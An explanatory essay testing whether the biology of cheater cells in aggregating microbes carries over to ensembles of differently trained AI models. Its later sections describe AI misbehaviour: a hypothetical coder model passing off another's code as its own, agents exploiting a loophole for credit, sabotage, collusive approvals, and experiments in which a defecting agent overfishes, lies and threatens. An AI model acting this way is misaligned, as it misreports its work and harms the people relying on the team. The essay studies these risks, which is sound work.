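# Where the cheater-cell analogy fails for ensembles of different AI models

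## What are cheater cells, and what stops them from spreading?

Most multicellular organisms that people can see, from oak trees to whales, grow from a single cell. Some microbes instead live as separate cells and crawl together to form one structure when food runs out. Biologists call this aggregative multicellularity. Because the cells that gather may be unrelated, the group is vulnerable to cheaters, which are cell lineages that benefit from the group while contributing less than their share. A cheater can therefore leave more descendants within the group than its neighbours do. The term "cheater" does not imply intention.

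By analogy, a system that combines differently trained AI models would be open to the same kind of exploitation as a body formed by unrelated cells. How far this is true depends on what gives cheating cells an advantage and what stops them. Most of the evidence on both comes from two soil microbes.

### How separate cells build a fruiting body

*Dictyostelium discoideum*, a social amoeba, spends most of its life as a single cell that hunts bacteria in forest soil and reproduces by dividing in two. When the bacteria run out, the starving amoebae release a chemical signal and crawl towards its source. They form a mound of some 10,000 cells, which lengthens into a slug a few millimetres long and creeps towards heat and light (Washington University in St. Louis, *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*). The slug then stops and becomes a fruiting body, a thin stalk with a ball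 of spores on top. The hardy spores can wait for better conditions. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium discoideum* (Larsen, Jahan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a passing invertebrate may carry them to a place with more food.

The cells that form the stalk die without leaving descendants, and the stalk lifts the other cells to where they can disperse. *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007) puts the share of cells that die this way at about 25%, while *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) gives 20%.

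If every cell in the fruiting body belongs to one clone, it makes no genetic difference which cells end up in the stalk. But in a chimera, a fruiting body that contains two or more genotypes, a lineage that supplies fewer stalk cells gets more than its share of the spores. Walker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cheater. An obligate cheater cannot form a working fruiting body on its own, so it depends on exploiting another lineage. A facultative cheater gains an advantage in a chimera but still fruits normally when alone.

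The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is only distantly related to the amoeba, but its life cycle is similar. It hunts other bacteria in groups, and when it starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body. A larger share of the cells die than in the amoeba. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, a review of both species, reports that more than 90% do. Some cells that don't become spores may survive, since *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes some that stay in their ordinary rod shape.

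### Why relatedness matters

At first sight natural selection should remove any tendency to die in a stalk, because the cells that die pass nothing on. The standard answer comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who pointed out in 1964 that a gene can also spread through copies of itself in other individuals. His rule says that selection favours a costly act of help when

rb > c

where c is the reproduction that the helper gives up, b is the reproduction that the recipients gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a dying stalk cell forgoes one descendant and the spores above it gain three. Selection then favours the sacrifice whenever r is greater than one third.

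Relatedness in this sense measures how much likelier than chance two group members are to share a gene. For a cheater gene, Gilbert and colleagues write it as

r = (py − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the frequency of the cheater gene in the whole population and py is its frequency in the groups that cheaters belong to. Say that 10% of all the amoebae in a patch of soil carry the gene. If the cells mix thoroughly before they gather, each group is also 10% cheater, so py equals p and r is zero. If each group grows from one cell, a cheater finds only other cheaters around it, py is 1, and so is r. If a cheater's group is on average 55% cheater, r is 0.45/0.90, or one half.

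So r depends on which cells end up next to each other. Two populations can contain the same genotypes in the same proportions and differ completely in relatedness, because the genotypes mix in one and stay apart in the other. Low relatedness therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lot of genetic variety, and assuming that it does would lead to misreading several of the experiments below.

Animals and plants have a high r because each body grows from a single cell, a stage of the life cycle called the single-cell bottleneck. Mutation can still produce a cheater inside the body, but Jahan and colleagues explain that it benefits for only one generation. Its offspring grow into bodies made entirely of cheaters, which have no cooperating cells to exploit.

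Aggregating microbes have no such guarantee, but their cells divide in place and do not travel far, so relatives tend to stay together. Jahan and colleagues cite laboratory work in which a couple of millimetres between founding spores was enough to produce patches of close relatives. Recognition between cell surfaces may also help, although it sorts strains only weakly in *D. discoideum*.

### How closely related are the cells in nature?

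Before 2007, nobody had measured relatedness inside wild fruiting bodies of *D. discoideum*. An earlier estimate for amoebae in 0.2 grams of soil was 0.52, low enough to allow a lot of cheating. Gilbert and colleagues found wild fruiting bodies, most of them on deer dung at a field station in Virginia.

The researchers measured relatedness in two ways. For 88 fruiting bodies, they extracted DNA from the whole structure and examined three highly variable stretches. Sixty-eight (77%) showed the pattern of a single clone. This method doesn't measure how much each clone contributes to a chimera, so they assumed equal shares, which lowers the estimate, and got a minimum relatedness of 0.86. For another 75 fruiting bodies, they grew 1,039 spores separately and typed each one. Sixty-nine (92%) held one clone, and the other six held two or three. Relatedness across all 75 was 0.975.

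They then looked for cheaters directly by germinating 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies and watching each resulting clone develop. If obligate cheaters were getting into fruiting bodies in appreciable numbers, some of these clones should have failed to fruit, but all of them fruited.

Spores from one fruiting body are mostly copies of each other, so the screen is closer to 95 independent samples than to 3,316. If one wild fruiting body in a hundred contained an obligate cheater, a sample of 95 would miss it more than a third of the time. Gilbert and colleagues conclude only that such cheaters are absent or very rare in fruiting bodies, and add that some might exist outside them. That is enough for their purpose, since a cheater that doesn't get into fruiting bodies isn't exploiting other cells.

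### A cheater that wins in every mixture and still cannot invade

Cheaters may be absent in the wild because relatedness keeps them out, or simply because the mutations that cause cheating are harmful. To separate these explanations, Gilbert and colleagues measured how a known cheater mutant fared at different levels of mixing. The mutant lacks a working copy of the gene fbxA, whose protein normally helps break down an enzyme that matters in development.

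While food lasts, the mutant on its own grows as fast as the normal strain. To see what happens under starvation, the researchers prepared six populations with 0, 5, 25, 50, 75 and 100% mutant cells, starved them, and counted the spores. In all four mixtures, the mutant made up a larger share of the spores than of the starting cells. But total spore production fell as the share of mutants rose, and the pure mutant population produced few spores or none. The result was similar on deer dung, where the mutant formed visible structures on one pellet out of five, and those structures contained no spores.

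Whether the mutant can spread depends on which of these effects is larger. In a fully mixed population, every group has the same proportion of mutants and suffers the same loss of spores, so only the mutant's advantage inside the group affects whether it spreads. The mutant therefore spreads, at least up to the 75% that the researchers tested, and spore production falls as it does.

When groups differ, the loss falls mainly on the mutants themselves. When a mutant has only just appeared in a large population, nearly all normal cells are in purely normal groups, so the mutant has to do better than a normal cell does there. Because p is almost zero, the formula for relatedness simplifies to r = py, so the share of mutants in a laboratory mixture can stand in for r. Gilbert and colleagues multiplied the mutant's advantage inside each mixture by that mixture's total spore output. The product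 fell below the fitness of normal cells at about r = 0.25, and above that value the mutant cannot invade. Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies is far higher, at 0.86 to 0.975.

Gilbert and colleagues repeated the calculation using a larger cheating advantage that an earlier study had found for the same mutant. The mutant still could not invade at the relatedness they had measured in nature. They state that this result assumes the mutant would behave in the field as it does in the laboratory.

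### The sum for a rare cheater

The fbxA result concerns one gene. Gilbert and colleagues also give a general formula for any rare cheater that escapes the stalk. Its advantage over a normal cell is

[c(1 − k)0.75 + (1 − c)]/0.75 − 1

Here c is the share of the cheater's fruiting bodies that are clonal, containing only its own kind, and not Hamilton's cost. The fraction of fitness the cheater loses in those bodies is k. The 0.75 is the chance that a normal cell survives when a quarter of the cells die as stalk. In a clonal fruiting body the cheater has no one to exploit, so it gets the normal 0.75 reduced by the fraction k. In a chimera it avoids the stalk and gets 1. The formula averages the two, divides by what a normal cell gets, and subtracts 1, so a positive result means the cheater spreads.

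If a cheater occurred only in chimeras, c would be 0 and its advantage would be 1/0.75 − 1, or about +0.33, the most any stalk-avoider can gain. An obligate cheater loses everything when alone (k = 1). If 92% of fruiting bodies are clonal, as observed, its advantage is 0.08/0.75 − 1, or −0.89, so it leaves about a tenth as many descendants as a normal cell. With the lower estimate of 77%, its advantage is still −0.69.

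For an obligate cheater, the break-even point is c = 0.25. In the formula, this equals the share of cells that die as stalk, because escaping that death is the cheater's only gain. The fbxA mutant happens to stop spreading at a relatedness of 0.25 too, but that figure comes from spore counts, in which the mutant also lowered the output of the mixed groups.

Milder cheaters also face a tight limit. Setting the formula to zero and solving for k gives k = (1 − c)/(3c), so at c = 0.92 a cheater can spread only if it loses less than about 3% of its fitness when alone. Gilbert and colleagues give a more cautious limit of 0.166, which assumes that about two thirds of fruiting bodies are clonal, roughly the bottom of the statistical range around their lower estimate. Cheaters that do little or no harm when alone can still spread, but they are also the least dangerous to the group.

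### Experiments in which cheaters did spread

If high relatedness holds cheaters back, removing it should let them spread. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Sara Fox, Joan Strassmann and David Queller tested this with *D. discoideum* and published the results in 2011. According to Walker and colleagues, who later sequenced the surviving lines, the researchers started 24 lines from a single laboratory clone. In each round they let the amoebae feed, gather and fruit, then collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and spread a million of them on a fresh plate. They did this 31 times, for about 290 generations.

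All 24 lines began with the same genotype, so the low relatedness came from the mixing. Whenever a mutation created a cheater, the next round scattered its descendants among a million cells, nearly all of which lacked the mutation.

By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their own ancestor when the researchers mixed the two (18 in Strassmann's slides on the experiment). On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, and in the worst line 69% could not. As in the fbxA experiment, mixtures with more non-fruiting cells produced fewer spores.

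Walker and colleagues tested whether the amoebae lost the ability to fruit because they didn't need it in a laboratory, where an experimenter moves the spores. They ran a parallel experiment in which the amoebae never reached the multicellular stage. If disuse were the cause, non-fruiting mutants should have become common there too, but they hardly increased. Something that happens during the multicellular stage therefore favoured these mutants in the original lines, and cheating is the most likely explanation.

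In the 2011 work, Sara Fox and her colleagues also studied how often such mutants arise. They let 90 lines accumulate mutations by repeatedly growing a new colony from one randomly chosen amoeba, which leaves natural selection almost nothing to act on. According to Washington University in St. Louis, none of the lines lost the ability to fruit over almost a thousand generations. From the resulting upper limit on the mutation rate, the researchers calculated that a colony restarted from a single cell each time could grow to as many cells as a blue whale has without cheaters causing it to collapse.

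That last step is a calculation, but Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) compared high and low relatedness directly in another organism, the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, whose individuals can fuse with one another. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, they let two variants of the fungus evolve, one able to fuse with other individuals and one unable to. Spore yield fell in every line that could fuse, by a factor of three on average, and the researchers traced the loss to mutants that put less into the shared body and did better when they fused with normal partners. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse.

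### Collapse in *Myxococcus*

The bacterial experiments, which are older, show that the ability to cheat can arise as a by-product of losing something else. *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution* (Velicer, Kroos and Lenski, 1998) examined 12 populations after 1,000 generations in conditions where social behaviour had no role. In 2000 the same three researchers took clones from several of these populations, along with mutants with known defects in development, and mixed them with normal bacteria. Some of the clones, and two of the mutants, formed more than their share of the spores. Michigan State University, where the work took place, announced it as a sign that cheaters may be common in natural populations. The evolved clones had no opportunity to cheat during the 1,000 generations, so selection cannot have favoured them for cheating.

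Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, tracked how such cheaters affect a population over time. According to a project page on the experiment, *MyxoEE-2*, the cheaters fail to make signal molecules needed for development, so they form few or no spores alone, but they respond to the signals of others. Each of three different cheaters started at 1% of a population, with 99% cooperators, and the mixtures then went through five cycles of growth in broth and starvation on plates.

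In some mixtures, cheaters and cooperators coexisted because the cheater's advantage depended on how common it was. In others, the cheaters multiplied until too few cells were left to supply the signals, and the population crashed. Jahan and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which cheating drove a whole population to extinction. *MyxoEE-2* also reports crashes that wiped out the cheaters while the cooperators survived, and one cheater mutated into a cooperator that its own parent strain could not exploit. Obligate cheaters deplete the cooperators they depend on, and what happens when cooperators run low seems to depend partly on chance.

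### When structure helps the cheater

The evidence so far consistently indicates that high relatedness stops cheaters and low relatedness lets them in. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) examined intermediate relatedness in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, and the results were not what they expected.

The researchers treated each plate of amoebae as if it were one organism, and began with 1% of a non-fruiting cheater and 99% of its normal ancestor. The amoebae either grew outwards from the centre of the plate, which tends to produce sectors of close relatives, or started from all over it. To transfer spores to the next plate, the researchers took 16 spore heads, either from one spot or from 16 spots around a circle. Each of the four combinations of growth pattern and transfer method had six plates and went through five cycles of growth.

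| Growth | Spores for the next plate | Predicted relatedness | What the cheater did |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the centre | From one spot | High | Failed to invade |
| From the centre | From 16 spots | Intermediate | Rose on all six plates, and rose most |
| From all over | From one spot | Intermediate | Failed to invade |
| From all over | From 16 spots | Low | Rose on four of six plates |

Cheaters thus did best at a predicted intermediate level of relatedness, and at the other intermediate level they did not spread at all. Inglis and colleagues found that this was because the mutant, besides cheating in the fruiting body, grew slightly faster than its ancestor. Growth from the centre should have separated cheaters from their victims, but it also gave this faster-growing mutant an advantage. Strains growing outward compete for empty space over more generations, so a small lead can build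 up, and the faster strain blocks the slower one from new ground.

Inglis and colleagues predicted the relatedness in each treatment from earlier work rather than measuring it. They also concede that taking spores from one spot may have stopped the cheaters partly by luck, since a strain that starts at 1% is easy to miss. Relatedness (r) does not set the amount of cheating by itself, because Hamilton's rule also includes the benefit (b) and cost (c) of cooperating. A mutant that gains at several points in its life can have a very different balance of the two.

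Other results are consistent with this. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, put *M. xanthus* through tight and loose population bottlenecks and followed four cooperative traits. The tight bottlenecks favoured only two, growth and fruiting-body formation. Cheaters also face obstacles besides relatedness. *Shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* reports that chimeras containing obligate cheaters build shorter stalks, which probably makes them worse at dispersal. That would hold the cheater back in the wild even if it had plenty of partners to exploit, but a short stalk does little harm in a laboratory, where someone harvests the spores by hand. Some researchers doubt that cheating matters much in wild amoebae at all.

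### The four links

Behind all these experiments is one causal chain, and an argument that takes cheater cells as a model for anything else has to find each part of it in the new case:

1. **Heritable variation.** Members of the group differ in how much they contribute, and their descendants inherit the difference.
2. **An advantage in copying within the group.** Those that contribute less leave more copies of themselves than their groupmates do.
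3. **Spread.** This advantage outweighs whatever they lose when their group does badly, so they become more common from one generation to the next.
4. **Decline of the group.** As they become common, the group produces less, and it may collapse.

A heritable failure to contribute doesn't guarantee an advantage in mixtures, nor does an advantage guarantee that a mutant will spread, or spreading that it will do visible damage. Inglis and colleagues isolated nine clones that had heritably lost the ability to fruit, and only two gained any advantage in mixtures. The fbxA mutant has the advantage in every mixture but still cannot spread where relatedness is high. Facultative cheaters can spread without doing visible damage. Walker and colleagues cite a screen that found more than 100 genes whose loss seems to produce such cheaters. Researchers have since studied two of these genes closely, and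 mutants of both form normal fruiting bodies when they are alone.

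## What does the analogy say about AI systems built from different models?

Companies and researchers often combine several AI models in one system. If the models were trained differently, the system is a heterogeneous ensemble, and each model, together with its prompt and tools, is a component. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least two of the components to run on different language models, so copies of one model with different prompts would not qualify.

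AI systems built from different models usually involve two kinds of company. A developer trains a model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An integrator combines models, often from other companies, into one system.

### Four ways to combine models

In a debate panel, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A judge, which may be another model, then decides on a final answer. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) describes an early version that used several instances of a language model. Wang and colleagues mention a later version, Heter-MAD, that uses the outputs of different models.

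A pipeline divides the work by role, so that one component plans, another carries out the plan and a third reviews the result. MetaGPT, one of the systems Wang and colleagues survey, does this by writing standard workflows into the prompts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decision. Those agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

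In a routed pool, a router decides which model handles each piece of work. It may choose once per question or far more often. FusionRoute, the system in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), chooses a model for every token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step) and adds its own correction.

In an open market, agents that belong to different people meet, trade and compete, and no integrator picks the whole set. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues expect more and more AI assistants to act for individual users. They warn that these assistants can each serve their own user well and still produce a bad result for everyone.

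These arrangements differ in what a component could gain. Every member of a debate panel answers every question, whatever it contributed last time. In a routed pool, the component that the router rates highest gets the most work, and in a market, a successful agent may attract more users.

### A coding team with one free rider

Suppose an integrator builds a coding team from five models, each from a different developer. One designs the program, two (Coder A and Coder B) write the code, one reviews it and one tests it. Coder B waits until Coder A has saved some work, copies it, renames a few variables and submits it as its own. Both coders now appear productive in the team's log, although only Coder A has written anything.

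Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, describe a hypothetical team with the same five roles, but they don't say that its models differ. A component of this team might cut its reasoning short, withhold useful information, approve code after only a quick look, or pass its work on to others. Yu and Pant define free-riding as contributing less than would be best for the team while benefiting from what the others contribute.

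A team member has an incentive to do less because it supplies all of its own effort but, with equal sharing, receives only 1/n of the benefit in a team of n. If a task takes 5 units of effort from Coder B and earns the five-model team 12 units of benefit, Coder B's share is 2.4, so it does better by not making the effort. Yu and Pant build on a result by the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that when members share the output equally and nobody can observe individual contributions perfectly, the only stable outcome is for everyone to do as little as possible. Talking doesn't help, because the members already understand each other and their interests still conflict.

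The analogy's weak point is Yu and Pant's assumption that each component pays for its own computing. In an ordinary coding team, the integrator pays. A language model loses nothing by working longer unless its training penalised long answers or someone has given it a budget. Coder B may therefore save nothing by copying, in which case its copying would need another explanation, such as training that rewarded it for reporting finished tasks.

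### Failures that look like free-riding

A team of models can also do badly without any cheating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify such failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. They distinguish three types:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective.
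- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly differ. It includes any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, so overfishing counts as well as war.
- Collusion is cooperation that people did not want.

Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence and vulnerability to attack separately, since these don't depend on what the agents are trying to achieve.

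In these terms, free-riding is a form of conflict. If Coder B's only objective were a good program, copying Coder A's work would not help it. Hammond and colleagues point out that two people rarely have exactly the same objectives, but that designers can more easily give several AI agents the same one. This counts against the analogy, because nobody can assign a goal to an amoeba. Coder B will free-ride only if its training left it with some other tendency, such as seeking credit, that the shared instructions don't override. This tendency doesn't have to be a conscious aim, just as a cheating cell's isn't.

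Differences in training can do damage without any such tendency. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both specialised models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, so this is miscoordination. The coding team would have the same problem if its two coders stored dates in incompatible formats.

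Incompetence can also look like free-riding. Wang and colleagues found that on some tasks a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak models together. They attributed this to the weak model ignoring or misreading the strong one's complicated reasoning. An integrator who looked only at the results might conclude that the weak model was free-riding, even though it gained nothing by failing.

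Giving a component the same job alone can rule out incompetence. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for safety, testing whether agents that step in to stop a harm when working alone still do so in a team. But the comparison doesn't rule out poor communication. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one member pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups did worse even though no member was exploiting the others.

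Some of this field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures how readily a model gives up its own reasoning and goes along with its peers. It calls this "cognitive loafing", a term that recalls people who slack off in large teams. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that "cheater" agents in a Google DeepMind mathematics experiment exploited a loophole to get credit for problems. These agents were cheating the organisers, whereas a biological cheater exploits its own group.

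Sabotage is easier to distinguish from free riding, because a saboteur damages the others' work, while a free rider needs that work to succeed. Anthropic observed sabotage among copies of the same model after giving them incompatible instructions for one piece of software. Collusion is close to the opposite of cheating. If Coder B and the reviewer approved each other's work without reading it, they would be cooperating at the expense of the people they work for.

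To show that Coder B is free-riding, then, the integrator would need evidence that B could have written the code, had the information to do so, and got credit for Coder A's work instead. The last point may be the hardest to establish. Hammond and colleagues list credit assignment (working out whose actions led to a result) as a difficulty even for agents that share an objective.

### The argument in five steps

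Most existing comparisons between bodies and groups of AI agents concern cancer. Informal posts online liken it to misalignment in multi-agent systems. One describes a hypothetical population of robots that build other robots, in which a defective line copies itself undetected. The paper *Norms at a Price* (2026) discusses the biologist Michael Levin's view that cancer cells are no more selfish than other cells but have narrower goals, because they have lost contact with the rest of the body. It draws a parallel with large populations of agents, where the others observe each agent less closely. According to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), "robot cancer" is not a problem for now because engineers mostly build machines from parts with very little autonomy, though this could change.

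Cancer is the wrong model for the danger of mixing, though. A tumour starts with a mutation in a body that grew from a single cell, so the cells it exploits are its close relatives. If cancer were the right comparison, an ensemble of identical copies would be at risk too. The worry about different models needs a case in which unrelated cells come together from the start, and that is what the aggregating microbes provide. No published author seems to have set out this version in full, so the following is a reconstruction:

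1. Social amoebae and myxobacteria build fruiting bodies by gathering separate cells, which may have different genotypes.
2. In a mixed fruiting body, a lineage that contributes less than its share can leave more spores than its neighbours.
3. Where mixing is common, such cheaters can spread, and the population then produces fewer spores.
4. An integrator builds a heterogeneous ensemble by gathering separate components, which have had different training.
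5. Therefore, a component that contributes less than its share can gain at the others' expense, free-riding components will become more common, and ensembles will produce worse work.

The experiments on mixed populations support the first three steps, and step 4 just describes what an integrator does. The move to step 5 is doubtful. This matters in practice because an integrator who accepted it would have a reason to build the team from copies of one model, the nearest equivalent of a body grown from one cell.

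The argument relies on four pairs:

| Microbes | AI ensemble | Coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Component | Coder B |
| Genotype | Training | How its developer trained Coder B |
| Fruiting body | Joint output | The finished program |
| Spores | Whatever a component gains | Unclear |

The third pair, a fruiting body and a program, is a looser match than it seems. The cells that build a fruiting body become part of it, including those that die in the stalk. Models that write a program don't become part of it, and writing it doesn't use them up.

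The last pair has no obvious counterpart in AI. Coder B gets credit in a log. Because of that credit, a router might send it more work, the integrator might run more copies of it, or its developer might train the next model differently, but the credit might also have no effect. A spore germinates into an amoeba that carries its parent's genes, and it is an open question whether anything a component gains has a similar effect.

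### Which differences matter

Any two things differ in countless ways, so a critic of the analogy has to show that a particular difference matters. Counting similarities does little to defend it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein. Being the same colour is a relation between swans that has the same logical structure as congruence between line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

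The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table, with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case, and focused on how the items within each column affect one another. Under her test, the familiar case must contain a real causal connection, and the analogy fails if the new case turns out to lack something essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, but later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so for Hesse the analogy was no longer acceptable.

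Hesse did not define "essential", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what is essential depends on what the analogy is for. Paul Bartha's 2010 account addresses this by starting from the reasoning in the familiar case. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, so Bartha would list the features that the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in boxes. If so, that is a critical disanalogy, and the argument fails however many other similarities there are.

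The cheater-cell argument is a chain of four links: heritable variation, an advantage in copying, spread and decline. None of these links depends on what the system is made of, and Hamilton's rule has no term for material either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The fact that cells are made of carbon compounds and computers run on silicon chips therefore does not weaken the analogy.

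The analogy could fail if the models don't reproduce, because its second and third links are both about copying. If Coder B's free-riding never leads to more copies of Coder B, or of anything that inherits its habits, the integrator will still have only one bad component next year. Coder B could go on taking credit for Coder A's work, since Yu and Pant's reasoning about shared rewards doesn't involve reproduction, but free-riding would not spread in the way that step 5 predicts.

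We don't have to decide in advance whether the missing counterpart to spores is such a gap. John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features of the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one, and for now spores are one of them. An analogy with an open question like this can still give a reason to investigate, which is often all such arguments are meant to do. But until someone finds out whether components multiply at all, it can't support a prediction that free-riding components will multiply.

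## Do the models in an ensemble reproduce?

Free-riding can spread among AI models only if it leads to more free riders. Biologists have a test for this that also applies to nonliving things.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), wrote that a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold:

1. Individuals differ from one another in form or behaviour.
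2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to future generations.

The conditions leave open how inheritance works. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve even if its members passed on their traits through culture. The individuals don't have to be alive, either. He described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Copying errors produced new variants, which under some conditions multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that interfered with copying, one variant doubled in 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1.

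So software could evolve too, but variety alone isn't enough. Lewontin contrasted the RNA with the mixture of molecules that probably existed before life began. Those molecules formed through ordinary chemical reactions, and none of them served as a template for new ones, so natural selection couldn't act on them without reproduction.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), argues that the third condition is stricter than necessary, because only the trait has to be heritable, not reproductive success. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring, and the offspring inherit their height. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. Godfrey-Smith also quotes a version by the biologist John Endler, which requires a consistent relationship between the trait and survival or reproduction.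 For an AI ensemble, the trait is free-riding, so the question is whether free-riding consistently leads to more copies.

### Checking the coding team

The coding team from the previous section has five models from five developers, and Coder B passes off Coder A's work as its own. The team meets the first condition because its members behave differently.

It also comes close to meeting the heredity condition. When the integrator starts another copy of Coder B, the copy has the same weights and probably the same habits. A new version from the developer is less certain to share the habit, because different training may have removed it. But Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. Version 2 of Coder B would meet that requirement if it behaved more like version 1 than like other companies' models.

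Only the remaining condition fails. People run more copies of some models than others, but in this team the integrator's settings fix the number at one copy of each. Even if Coder B takes credit for Coder A's work on a thousand projects, the team will still contain one Coder B.

The number of copies may rise for other reasons. Suppose the integrator runs 100 such teams, so that 100 of the 500 components are Coder B, or 20%. If business grows and the integrator runs 300 teams, 300 of the 1,500 components will be Coder B, which is still 20%. Coder B has three times as many copies as before, but so does Coder A, whereas a cheater in a chimera increases its share.

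Without copying tied to its behaviour, then, a component that defects cannot spread by defecting. The biological chain breaks at its second link.

Coder B's share can change without any copying. If the integrator drops the reviewer to save money, Coder B goes from 20% of the team to 25%. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case, which he calls culling, where one type becomes more common only because the other dies faster. He largely accepts the view that culling is part of natural selection but isn't enough on its own to count as natural selection. Dropping honest components could raise the proportion of free riders in a team, but not their number.

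Human control doesn't rule out selection. Farmers choose which cows breed, and herds change as a result. Godfrey-Smith doesn't distinguish natural from artificial selection in his conditions, because he thinks the difference has no theoretical importance within biology. The ordinary coding team is protected because the integrator's decisions about copying don't depend on free-riding, and a different rule for copying could remove that protection.

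*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), by the microbiologist Paul Rainey, describes an experiment that shows how much such a rule can do. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two bacterial strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, discarded the rest, and used samples from each chosen community to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds because they grew slightly faster. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, both colours persisted. The communities could reproduce only through the researchers' rule.

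An integrator could do the same to AI components by regularly duplicating those with the most credit and deleting the rest. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call arrangements in which people set the criteria and control reproduction "breeder" scenarios. The no-spread result therefore holds for a team with fixed members. Whether it holds for other teams depends on how the integrator chooses which components to duplicate and delete.

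### One defector can ruin a small group

In social amoebae, a cheater has to multiply before it does much harm. A new mutation starts in a single cell, and one cell that avoids the stalk makes no noticeable difference to a mound of 10,000 cells. But one free rider in a team of five models is already a fifth of the group.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage one uncooperative agent can do. They used an existing simulation called GovSim, in which four AI agents share a resource such as a fishery. In each round, the agents discuss how much to take and then decide separately. The game lasts 12 rounds unless they take so much that the resource runs out.

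The researchers instructed one of the four agents to behave in one of six uncooperative ways, including overfishing, making false promises and issuing threats. Another AI model planned the agent's moves and revised the plan after every round. For comparison, they also ran groups in which all four agents cooperated. They repeated this with six language models, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

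| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one defector | Runs lasting all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | Fell from 100% to 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | Fell from 100% to 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | Fell from 80% to 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | Fell from 20% to 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | Fell from 33% to 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% in both |

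In their summary, Kulshreshtha and colleagues say that cooperative groups always survive and that a single defector makes a group collapse within one to seven rounds. Only the two GPT models always survived without a defector. Groups running on Mistral 7B used up the resource in one round even when no agent had been told to defect. But for the other five models, adding a defector cut survival by 31% to 75%.

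A defector can cause the others to lose a lot without gaining much itself. One greedy plan was to take 25 units per round until the resource ran out in round 7, for a total of 145, compared with the 120 that an agent in a fully cooperative GPT group collected over the whole game. When a GPT-4.1-mini group included a defector, the average per agent fell to 47.7.

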